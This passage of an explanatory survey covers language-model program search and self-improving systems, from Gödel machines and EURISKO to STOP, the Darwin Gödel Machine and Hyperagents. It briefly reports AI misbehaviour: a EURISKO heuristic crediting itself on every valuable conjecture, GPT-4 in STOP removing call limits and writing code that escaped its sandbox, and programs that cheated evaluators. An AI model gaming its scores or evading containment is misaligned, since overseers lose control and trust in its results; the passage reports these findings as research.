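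Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion on similar problems. Their method is plain hill climbing. In its main version, a language model writes 512 edits of the best program so far, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as well. On the 26-circle problem, the method took under five hours on eight processors and beat every published result, although only by about three parts in a billion. On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues tried adding the usual protections against dead ends: building on several high-scoring programs, adding programs chosen for being unlike the others, and running 64 sub-populations. Each one made the results worse on average. These experiments were also small, with three runs for each main method.

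On the problem of sums and differences of sets, every method tested stalled at about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. The starting code searched among integers below 250, while the best known solutions use integers that may run into the millions. Hill climbing reached 99% with a different model, no starting code and a hint about what good solutions look like.

### Why the results differ

Researchers measure the resources a search uses in different ways. CodeEvolve's ablations let each version test the same number of programs, which ignores the full system's longer prompts. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. The evolutionary systems used about six times as many tokens per program as independent sampling. With equal tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less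 in 12 of 15 comparisons, and by 23% to 28% in the other three.

Oved and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that the advantage of evolution is often an artefact of the accounting. After they removed programs that cheated the evaluator, counting tokens instead of programs reduced the average advantage only from 9% to 7%. The extra samples helped little because sampling had nearly stopped improving. A margin of 5% is also not always small. On circle packing, evolution led by up to 4%, while AlphaEvolve's record improved on the previous one by only 0.07%.

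Counting tokens overstates the expense of methods that mostly read, because model providers charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. On ten of the contest problems, Xu and colleagues' token budget cost $6.11 per problem for independent sampling but $3.56 for the port of ShinkaEvolve, which keeps an archive and used most of its tokens on reading. The lower price would not be enough for the port to beat refinement, since it still lost with twice the tokens.

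Asking the model for several programs in one call can also lower the price, because the programs share the cost of a single prompt. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that TurboEvolve, an island-based system that does this, tested as many programs as OpenEvolve for 71% less money on average and had better final results in 13 of 16 comparisons. If most of the cost comes from running the programs, as it can with AlphaEvolve, the length of the prompt hardly matters and the number of programs tested is a fair measure of cost.

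A larger budget may also favour evolution. In Oved and colleagues' token comparison, doubling the number of independent samples improved the best score by between 0% and 3.6%, while the evolutionary systems were still improving when the comparison ended. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern in control programs for mobile networks, within 64 programs per run. But these results support building on earlier programs, which hill climbing also does. Hill climbing can also succeed with larger budgets, since Beck and colleagues' circle-packing record took about 7,000 samples.

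Which system performs best can depend on how a search divides its budget. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared three systems in *Evolution or Illusion?* on a task of planning data transfers between cloud computers. One system came last when each had a single run and first when each had forty. Most published comparisons use one to three runs.

Another difficulty is that researchers usually have to run a rival's system in conditions it was not designed for. ShinkaEvolve's published results on AtCoder problems started from programs that another agent had written. Xu and colleagues' port had to write its first program from the problem statement, and the tokens this used, 279,000 on one problem, counted against the same budget. On the 26-circle problem, ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 when Gideoni and colleagues ran it with Gemini models, but its best result was 2.616 when Assumpção and colleagues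 ran it three times with a smaller model. Still, the ShinkaEvolve port was not the only one to do poorly in Xu and colleagues' tests, where a port of OpenEvolve also scored about 200 points below both refinement methods.

Many developers never compare their system with a random search on an equal budget. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that improve their own settings or code for recommending and ranking items, and none of the studies had made this comparison.

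The kind of problem also matters. The three large advantages that Oved and colleagues found all came from the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points in a triangle placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. They think that on this problem, edits to a good program keep improving it for a long time. Gideoni and colleagues' table is consistent with this, since independent sampling did worst there and sequential sampling matched AlphaEvolve. The size of the advantage also depends on the language model. On the data-transfer task, evolution and independent sampling were within about 5% of each other with one model, but evolution led by more than 50% with another.

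Hill climbing may do well in these tests because a language model can escape a dead end with a single large edit. Mutations in Avida and in the maze experiment were small, so a search could cross a gap only through intermediate candidates that it had kept. In three of CodeEvolve's tasks, between 86% and 94% of the model's edits replaced at least four-fifths of the parent program. A search that makes such large changes has less need to keep intermediate candidates. Starting afresh also adds variety without making any prompt longer, and independent refinement started afresh every six turns.

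Dead ends still occur. On one contest problem, FlashEvolve scored zero in 9 of its 18 runs. In each of those nine, the first program it kept passed none of the public test cases. Later programs that also passed none only tied with it, so the first program stayed ranked as the best and the search kept returning to it. A single long chain of revisions that continued after two failures instead of stopping wrote valid programs for the same problem nearly half the time.

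None of these comparisons used a deliberately deceptive problem like Lehman and Stanley's maze. They mostly show that an archive isn't worth keeping when a good program can be improved directly or a fresh attempt works nearly as well. An archive is more likely to be worth keeping when the route to a strong candidate runs through weaker ones and starting over takes a lot of compute. That may be the case for agents that rewrite their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which did worse without its archive.

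## How a system could improve itself directly

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes most of its name from the Gödel machine, which keeps no population and runs no benchmark. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a single program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. This is the purest form of direct self-improvement, because the program uses its own analysis to decide whether a change is worthwhile before making it.

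### Rewriting by proof

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share its running time, an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver deals with the outside world, and could be a standard learning program that controls a robot. It can be mediocre, since the machine may replace it later.

The machine also has a utility function, a formula for how well it is doing. A typical one is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime. Searching for proofs takes time the machine could use to earn rewards, so the formula accounts for the rewards lost during the search.

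The proof searcher works from axioms, which are statements it may use without proving them. Some describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what the initial software is, where rewards come from and how the environment may behave. Others supply the usual rules of arithmetic and probability. The axioms can fully describe the machine's own software without an infinite regress, for the same reason that a program can print its own source code.

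The searcher builds proofs by applying rules of logic to the axioms, and it has no instruction that could insert an invalid step. Alongside each proof it writes a candidate program that would carry out a rewrite. It is looking for a theorem of this form:

*u*(switch to the candidate at time *t*) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*)

If it finds one before time *t* has passed, the candidate takes control and may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher and the axioms. It may replace the utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

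Schmidhuber proves that such a rewrite is "globally optimal", and the argument depends on the right-hand side of the inequality. If the machine does not switch, the old program keeps running and searching, so the value of not switching already includes any better rewrites it would find later. If waiting were worth more, the inequality would be false, and a machine with consistent axioms could not prove it. A hill climber can accept a small gain that cuts it off from a larger one, but a Gödel machine would first have to prove that the small gain was worth more than continuing to search. "Globally optimal" here means only that switching now is better than waiting, given the axioms, the utility function and the original searcher, so the new program need not be the best one possible.

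Some useful proofs are easy. Schmidhuber gives the example of a quick edit that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. The machine may be able to prove that the edit is worth the time it takes without calculating how much reward it would get with or without the edit.

Most improvements an engineer would want are much harder to prove. The delivery firm's route planner would need axioms about traffic, drivers and the reliability of its records before it could prove that correcting the bridge's closing times would help. It would also have to compare the correction with everything the old program might have discovered instead. Even unlimited time would not always be enough, because any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must reject any rewrite that it cannot prove is good, even if the rewrite would be an improvement.

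Time is probably the tighter limit in practice. The initial searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, and a program's share of the running time falls exponentially with its length. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program of thirty instructions gets one part in 10³⁰ of the time. A computer that executes 10¹⁸ steps per second would take about 30,000 years to reach that program's first step. Schmidhuber's proof that the search is as fast as possible ignores constant factors such as this delay. A rewrite could make the searcher faster, but the slow initial searcher would first have to find the proof that justifies it.

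A proof-based system also has difficulty justifying a switch to a successor that reasons with the same axioms, because it cannot prove in general that whatever the successor proves is true. A consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, and by Löb's theorem it can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The machine can therefore check particular conclusions of its successor, but not the soundness of the successor's reasoning as a whole. It may be able to prove the soundness of a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Schmidhuber answers worries about later rewrites by pointing out that a proof of the inequality covers all the changes that follow from the first. That is correct if the machine finds such a proof, but it cannot use the most natural argument,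 which is that the successor will act only on what it has proved and that whatever it proves is true.

### EURISKO

Two decades earlier, Douglas Lenat had built a program that changed its own rules without proving anything. His first discovery program, AM, explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb. It found many known concepts but no powerful new heuristics for the fields it entered, and its discoveries dwindled. *EURISKO* (1983) describes AM's successor, which stored heuristics in the same form as every other concept, so one heuristic could examine and rewrite another.

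EURISKO had a heuristic for generalising anything that had succeeded many times. In one case, it applied this to another heuristic, replacing an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new version passed its preliminary relevance check much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. It followed each of these only some of the time and recorded the results. One that survived was a rule against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. This was recursive self-improvement on a small scale, because the change affected how EURISKO made later changes.

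EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. The game's rules filled more than a hundred pages, and each ship had about 50 adjustable features. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO mutated the fleet, at first at random, and simulated battles between the variants. After each battle it listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed design rules that would have favoured the winner. It checked those rules against earlier battles, then designed new fleets to test the ones that remained. The surviving rules restricted later mutations, so EURISKO combined evolutionary search with a form of diagnosis.

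The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. Many of its specific designs had become useless or illegal, but its more general design rules still worked. One was that the best value for almost any feature is nearly, but not quite, extreme.

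Lenat contributed a great deal to these wins. EURISKO ran for 1,300 hours, and after every twelve hours or so he removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. Ren and colleagues cite this dependence on a person's judgment as the main weakness of such systems, since EURISKO had no reliable way to work out for itself which rules deserved credit. One heuristic rose almost to the maximum rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of every valuable conjecture. Lenat had to put some of the code where the rest of the program couldn't change it.

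EURISKO was much less successful elsewhere. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found eleven valuable heuristics, but none was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. When it edited its own code, which Lenat had written in the programming language Lisp, most of the changes were useless or introduced bugs, although a few made the code faster. Lenat also let the program try to improve its control code, but this "always resulted in bugs".

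His explanation begins with AM, which defined a "set of sets" in a few lines of Lisp that checked whether something was a set and whether each of its members was a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout sensibly defines a related concept. Lisp suits mathematics so well that blind edits to short definitions often produced something meaningful. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, fewer of its edits were useful.

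Edits worked less well on heuristics from the start, because a heuristic's conditions and actions were often more than a page of code each. Lenat broke them up into dozens of labelled parts with specific purposes, which reduced the average piece from 60 lines to 3, and the edits began to work again. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, conclude that the choice of representation has a "crucial and unique role" in discovery. Much of what looked like the programs' insight therefore depended on the language that people had chosen for them. To keep making discoveries, EURISKO would have had to keep extending that language as it entered new fields. It sometimes added a new kind of part, about one for every seven heuristics, but Lenat describes such additions as rare.

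In 1987, Haase wrote in *Discovery Systems* that AM's promise "was not borne out". Lenat was by then building a large store of everyday knowledge by hand because he had decided that learning programs would not scale without one. His explanation is plausible, but it comes mostly from his own experience with the two programs. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to establish why it worked and why it stopped.

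### The Self-Taught Optimizer

A language model trained on code can supply some of the programming knowledge that EURISKO lacked. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short "improver". Given a task's scoring function *u*, a current solution *s* and a language model *L*, it asks the model for several better solutions and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is itself a program, so it can also be the solution that needs improving. Its own score is the average result it achieves over a set of tasks:

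*û*(*I*) = average of *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*))

Each round applies the current improver to its own code:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

The model stays frozen and only the scaffold changes. The model's prompt describes in general how the score works but does not include the tasks, so the model cannot write their answers into the improver.

The main task was to learn parity functions of ten bits from examples, some of them mislabeled. With GPT-4, average accuracy on new examples rose over the first three rounds, although a single run could get worse from one round to the next. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average fell. Only 3 of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs improved by at least 3%.

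With the original improver, the weaker model, GPT-3.5, scored 65% on the parity task and GPT-4 scored 61%, mainly because GPT-4 more often wrote elaborate solutions that ran out of time. GPT-3.5's problem was in changing the improver, where it had reasonable ideas but often wrote code that was too simple or wrong. For example, it proposed replacing text at random in a small share of a program's lines, which did little harm to short solutions but damaged the longer improver. Mixtral declined more slowly, partly because many of its edits were minor, such as better documentation.

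Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better GPT-4 improvers, produced by four rounds on noisy parity, and used it unchanged on five other tasks.

| Task | Starting solution | Original improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between strings on a grid | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a set of logical conditions | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
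| Splitting a network to cut the most links | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The gains transferred to every task, so the improver had not just specialised in noisy parity. But the gains don't establish that it had become better at improving improvers. The method assumes that this ability goes together with improving solutions to tasks, and Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that this need not be true.

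GPT-4 devised several general search strategies for the improver, commonly genetic algorithms. Many of these would have mutated random characters of a program, which almost never works, but the better versions asked the language model to do the mutation and recombination. GPT-4 also wrote improvers based on simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate, but less often as the search continues. One improver that survived ten rounds kept the three best solutions so far and alternated between refining them and trying something more unusual.

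A system designed to improve itself by rewriting its own code thus repeatedly turned to evolutionary search. Selection suited it because it could calculate a score and its edits were often wrong. STOP had also relied on selection from the beginning. GPT-4 analysed the code and suggested changes, and the improver kept whichever version scored best.

GPT-4's revisions often removed the written limits on how many calls the improver could make, supposedly to simplify the code. GPT-4 also wrote code that would run outside the protected environment meant to contain it in 0.42% of 10,000 test edits, while GPT-3.5 did so in 0.12%. Adding a warning did not reduce either rate.

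### A model of oneself and reliable predictions

Selection can work with only a score, but direct self-improvement also needs a sufficiently accurate model of the system and sufficiently reliable predictions of what a change will do.

The Gödel machine's axioms would give it a complete model of its own code. EURISKO had only a partial model of its code. It could make useful changes to functions whose parts were labelled with their purpose, expected form and typical running time, but only about half of its own functions had these labels. Lenat blamed the failed edits to its control code on its poor knowledge of programming and learning. GPT-4 could read every line of the STOP improver, but the improver was a small program, and most of the system's ability was in GPT-4's weights, which GPT-4 could neither read nor change.

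The more harm a bad edit does, the more often a system must be right about which edits will help. Code is easier to break than to improve, so suppose a good edit raises a system's score by 5 points and a bad one lowers it by 20. A system that adopts every edit it predicts will help then improves on average only if more than 80% of those edits are good. A reliable test that rejects bad edits removes this threshold, if the system has the resources to run it. This is why most recent systems that rewrite themselves test their edits instead of trying to prove that they help.

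Predictions can still save money if they are used to choose which edits to test first. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) uses a language model, which is never shown the benchmark, to compare the code of each new version of a coding agent with up to ten strong earlier versions and pick the better of each pair. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, whereas running an agent on 50 programming tasks cost $6. In 30 rewrites, the search raised an agent's score on the full benchmark from 14% to 35%. The Darwin Gödel Machine started from the same agent and reached 31% after 80 rewrites. It is uncertain how much of the improvement over the Darwin Gödel Machine came from the comparisons, because Fu and colleagues also used a different model to write the edits and reorganised the search so that slow tests did not hold it up. They still used benchmark results to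 guide the search and measure its success.

In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), a frozen model plays text-based games through a scaffold that it also edits. Before each round of edits, it has to write down what it expects to improve and what result would prove it wrong. It can also rewrite its editing procedure, while an outer layer of code stays fixed. Progress rose by 15 to 39 percentage points in four games of moderate difficulty but did not improve on NetHack, a much harder game. Zhou attributes this to the model lacking the necessary ability and the game giving too little useful feedback. STOP's results with weaker models also suggest that a scaffold can bring out ability a model already has but cannot make up for much that is missing.

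### What rewriting can add in principle

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, asks what a system can gain by rewriting itself if its outside resources stay the same. However often a program rewrites itself using a resource *A*, every working solver it produces is still a program that uses *A*, so it can solve only the yes-or-no problems that some program with access to *A* can solve. This holds even if the program also rewrites the part that does the rewriting. For example, an ordinary program cannot rewrite itself into one that correctly decides, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A new outside source of answers may enlarge the set of solvable problems, but a fixed, finite set of training data cannot on its own.

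This limit is very loose. The class is defined without regard to time or memory, so a program that needs a billion years counts the same as one that needs a second. Practical improvement consists mostly of turning the first kind of program into the second, and Lu's theorem does not limit that. The theorem therefore does not settle whether self-improvement could run away.

Lu's more useful result is that a learner can learn something without being able to certify that it has. Suppose a learner is trying to identify a parity function of three bits by querying a teacher. It asks about 110, 101 and 011, and the teacher replies 0, 1 and 1. These replies fit both the function that uses the first two bits and the one that uses only the third, but the two functions disagree about 100. A learner that had guessed the correct function could not yet know that it was right. Asking about 100 instead of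 011 would have identified the function, because the learner knows that the target is a parity function and that three independent questions are enough to identify one.

Lu proves that no general procedure can produce, for every pair of programs that always give an answer, a finite set of tests guaranteed to reveal any difference between them. A self-improving system can therefore pass every test it has and still be unable to show that its new version is correct on all other inputs. It can show this in special cases where it knows enough about the structure of the problem.

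In one of Lu's experiments, a learner stopped asking the teacher once its predictions stopped changing. When a tenth of the inputs came from the full range of possibilities and the rest from a narrower set, it stopped while its error rate was still above the 2% target in 193 of 600 trials. In another experiment, the learner could revise the program that chose its questions. After the common inputs changed, an average of 50% of future answers were certain during learning with the revised program, compared with 9% with a program that stayed fixed. But a simple rule that chose each question to add the most certainty did better than the revised program and used less computation.

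## Populations of agents that rewrite themselves

A coding agent is a program, so it can work on its own code as it would on any other code. Most such systems test every new version, and several keep a population of versions instead of only the latest. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with benchmark results.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine step by step

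In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from a single, deliberately simple agent with a frozen model, a short prompt and two tools. One tool ran shell commands, and the other could view, create or overwrite only whole files. They ran the search separately on two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problem reports from open-source Python projects, and the agent must change a project's code so that hidden tests pass. They used its "Verified" subset, 500 tasks that people had checked were solvable. Polyglot has 225 exercises in six programming languages. Each run lasted 80 iterations and produced one new agent per iteration.

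An iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. If an agent has solved a fraction *α* of its test tasks and has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + exp(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

The first factor rises with an agent's score, and the second falls as the agent has more children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05, about the same as a childless agent that solves 20%. Every agent that scores below 100% has some chance of being selected.

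Next, a language model diagnoses why the parent failed a task. It receives the parent's code, the log of the failed task, the attempted solution, and the hidden tests with their results. The model is told to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, written as a problem report that a software engineer could act on. In their main description, Zhang and colleagues have the parent analyse its own logs, but in practice they gave this job to a separate model, OpenAI's o1, with a prompt they wrote, because o1 reasoned better than the other models they could use. Using the hidden tests in the diagnosis could lead to hard-coded answers, but they found none when they inspected the logs and changes by hand.

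The parent then implements the suggestion in its own code, as it would for any other programming task. In both experiments, the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this step.

Testing is done in stages because running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Each new agent first attempts ten tasks to confirm that it can still edit code, and agents that pass attempt 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.

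Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, however low its score. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the new agents qualified.

The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on the SWE-bench tasks used in the search, and from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which the search had not used, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain about two-thirds as large as on the 50 tasks.

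Many of the changes were ones a human engineer might have made. The agents became able to view selected lines of a file and to replace a single piece of text instead of the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task, take earlier attempts into account, and have a language model choose the best solution. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two versions, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. Like the damaged programs that led to EQU in Avida, these versions led to a better descendant.

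These scores are now out of date. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026), Ren, Rong and colleagues put a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, into a similar starting agent with the same two kinds of tool. It solved 64% of 50 SWE-bench tasks that the Darwin Gödel Machine had used in its search. Replacing the model thus had a larger effect than the 80 rounds of changes to the scaffold in 2025.

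### What self-editing and the archive added

Zhang and colleagues also ran three altered versions of the system, each for 80 iterations. In one, improved agents still joined the archive, but the original agent made every edit. The other two changed how the system chose parents.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
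| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version with a fixed editor is ordinary evolutionary search with a language model as the variation operator. It gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot, so about 60% of the improvement did not depend on recursion. The rest is evidence that agents better at fixing other people's programs are also better at improving themselves, at least when both jobs are programming. The improved agents also broke themselves less often than the fixed editor broke the agents it edited, only 32.5% of which could still edit code. A simple explanation is that the original agent could only overwrite whole files, which becomes riskier as the files grow.

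The last row of the table overstates the value of the archive, because that version lacked both an archive and selection by score. It always built on the newest working agent, even when that agent was worse than its parent. The version that always used the best agent as the parent is closer to hill climbing and is a fairer comparison. It finished 10 points behind the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points behind on Polyglot.

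These gaps are probably real on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points. The evidence on SWE-bench is weaker because Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs there. The versions also ran for the same number of iterations on different budgets. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, compared with $10,000 for either the version with the fixed editor or the one that always used the newest agent. The full system produced more working agents, which qualified for more tests, so some of its lead may come from measuring more accurately which agents were good.

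Some of the improvements transferred well. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that had evolved there. The Polyglot agent brought a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. On 200 tasks, replacing the original scaffold with the one evolved on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. The scaffold that evolved on Polyglot hardly helped other models. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%, which is three more exercises out of 225 in each case. Zhang and colleagues also take these small gains as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but the results suggest that much of what the Polyglot search found was specific to o3-mini, the model used to test agents during that search.

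The agents could edit their own prompts, tools and control code, but they could not change the model's weights, the diagnosis prompt, the rule for choosing parents, the archive or the benchmark.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a high score is a good parent. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on finished runs. For each agent in a family tree, they compared the score that had guided the search with the best score any of its descendants had reached.

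An agent's own benchmark score was only weakly correlated with how good its best descendant turned out to be. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.285 on SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot. For SICA, a self-improving coding agent that always builds on its best version, the figures were 0.444 and 0.274. Even at the highest of these correlations, an agent's own score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's performance. An agent might solve more tasks because it tries each one three times, which doesn't improve its ability to edit code. Another might gain a better editing tool that improves scores only after its descendants have used it.

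Wang and colleagues therefore judge an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Their estimate is the share of all tests taken by the clade that its members passed:

estimate = (tests passed by the agent and its descendants) / (tests taken by the agent and its descendants)

Suppose one agent passes 12 of 20 tests and its descendants pass 20 of 60, so its estimate is 32/80, or 40%. A second agent passes 9 of 20, but its descendants pass 39 of 60, so its estimate is 48/80, or 60%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine favors the second agent, whereas a search guided by individual scores would favor the first.

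The choice of parent also allows for uncertainty. For each clade, the system draws a random success rate from the range that the clade's test results make plausible, and the agent whose clade has the highest draw becomes the parent. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is explored further. As the budget runs out, the draws become less random.

An estimate based on descendants would be expected to correlate with those descendants' success. To avoid this circularity, Wang and colleagues excluded the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing the best descendant. The remaining descendants still predicted the best descendant's score well, with correlations of 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. With equal weights, the advantage over the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA is much smaller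 on SWE-bench (0.512 against 0.406 and 0.444, respectively) but larger on Polyglot. The number of descendants may also confound the result, because agents that the search favours have more of them, which makes a high best score more likely.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates making agents from testing them. It tests one agent on one task at a time, so it can stop testing a new agent after a few failures. It adds an agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of existing agents. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

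When both systems started from the same agent, used the same models and ran 800 tests each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot, the scores were 30.5% and 27.1%. The systems differed much more in computing time. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor hours on SWE-bench and 347 on Polyglot, while the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231 and 2,385. Part of this reduction comes from making and testing agents in parallel, which does not depend on the clade estimate.

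A larger run used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests, and raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, this agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor. SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, scored 39.6% with the same model.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew exactly how good each agent's descendants would become could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that repeating a test does not change its expected result and that finding proofs requires no resources. Such knowledge is about as unrealistic as finding proofs without using resources, so the theorem mainly explains what the estimate is meant to approximate.

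Fu and colleagues criticise the use of random tasks because an agent that happens to draw easy ones will look better than it is. Their own search uses the same 50 tasks for every agent and has a language model compare agents' code before the slow tests finish. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) keeps the tests and uses them both to score agents and to compare how agents from different lineages approached the same task.

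### Making the improver editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the same program solves the coding tasks and edits the agents, so practice at one can help with the other. Outside programming, getting better at a task, such as writing poetry, does not by itself make an agent better at editing its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating the two jobs and making both editable. A hyperagent is a program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. In the first version, the meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code in a given folder. It has access to earlier agents, their test results and the number of iterations left. The archive and the rule for choosing parents are much the same as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

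On Polyglot, this general design did about as well as the older one. Its median score across five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The researchers then used two different tasks in a single run of 100 iterations. In one, the agent read an AI research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the other, it wrote a reward function, a formula for training a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk forward during the search, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which calls for jumping. The table gives the median results on the final tests.

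| System | Paper decisions | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

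Hyperagents clearly beat the unchanged Darwin Gödel Machine, but their lead over the hand-adapted version could be due to chance. Even so, the Hyperagents system found on its own roughly what people had supplied to that version.

The zeros in the first column are misleading because the starting agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format. Random guessing in that format would get about half of the accept-or-reject decisions right, so part of the rise to 0.710 came from fixing the format. With a fixed meta agent, the format was still not fixed after 100 iterations in the typical run.

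The most informative experiment tested whether a meta agent that had improved on some tasks was better at improving agents for a new one. Zhang and colleagues used the task of grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, where the agent has to predict the grade a human expert gave. They took hyperagents from the earlier runs and kept each meta agent fixed while it produced 50 new task agents. They then measured the gain in test score from the first task agent to the best new one.

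The original meta agent and agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine both achieved a median gain of 0.0, while the transferred hyperagents achieved 0.630. When the researchers transferred each part of the hyperagents alone, the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620 and the task agent gave 0.100. The earlier runs had therefore produced a meta agent that was better at improving other agents, and its skill was not limited to papers or robots.

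The meta agents had added tools to track their own work. One recorded scores across generations and calculated whether results were improving. Another was a memory in which the system stored explanations and plans. In one entry, the system wrote that generation 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine them. It later wrote that an attempt to correct the harshness had gone too far, so that the agent was accepting 94% of papers. The meta agents could use these notes, which resemble those of Turing's experimenter, in later edits.

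The gain of 0.630 needs the same caution as the paper results, because the first task agents again scored zero for not using the required format. In another experiment, the meta agents could keep changing during 200 iterations of mathematics grading. Runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640, and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. Experience from other tasks gave the system a head start, but there is no clear evidence that it led to higher final scores or that each improvement made the next one come faster.

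Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", citing the fixed tasks, frozen models and fixed testing procedures. In the main experiments, hyperagents also could not change how the search chose parents. Self-acceleration would require earlier improvements to make later ones faster or larger, and comparing final scores after 200 iterations is a weak test of that.

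### Reading the code instead of running the tasks

The systems described so far all test new agents on benchmark tasks to decide which ones to build on. Ren and colleagues asked whether an agent could improve without such tests. Their system, ELITE, chooses changes by reading code, which makes it the closest of these systems to direct self-improvement. Several of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's developers, including Schmidhuber, also worked on ELITE, so a poor set-up is less likely to have held back the older system when the two were compared.

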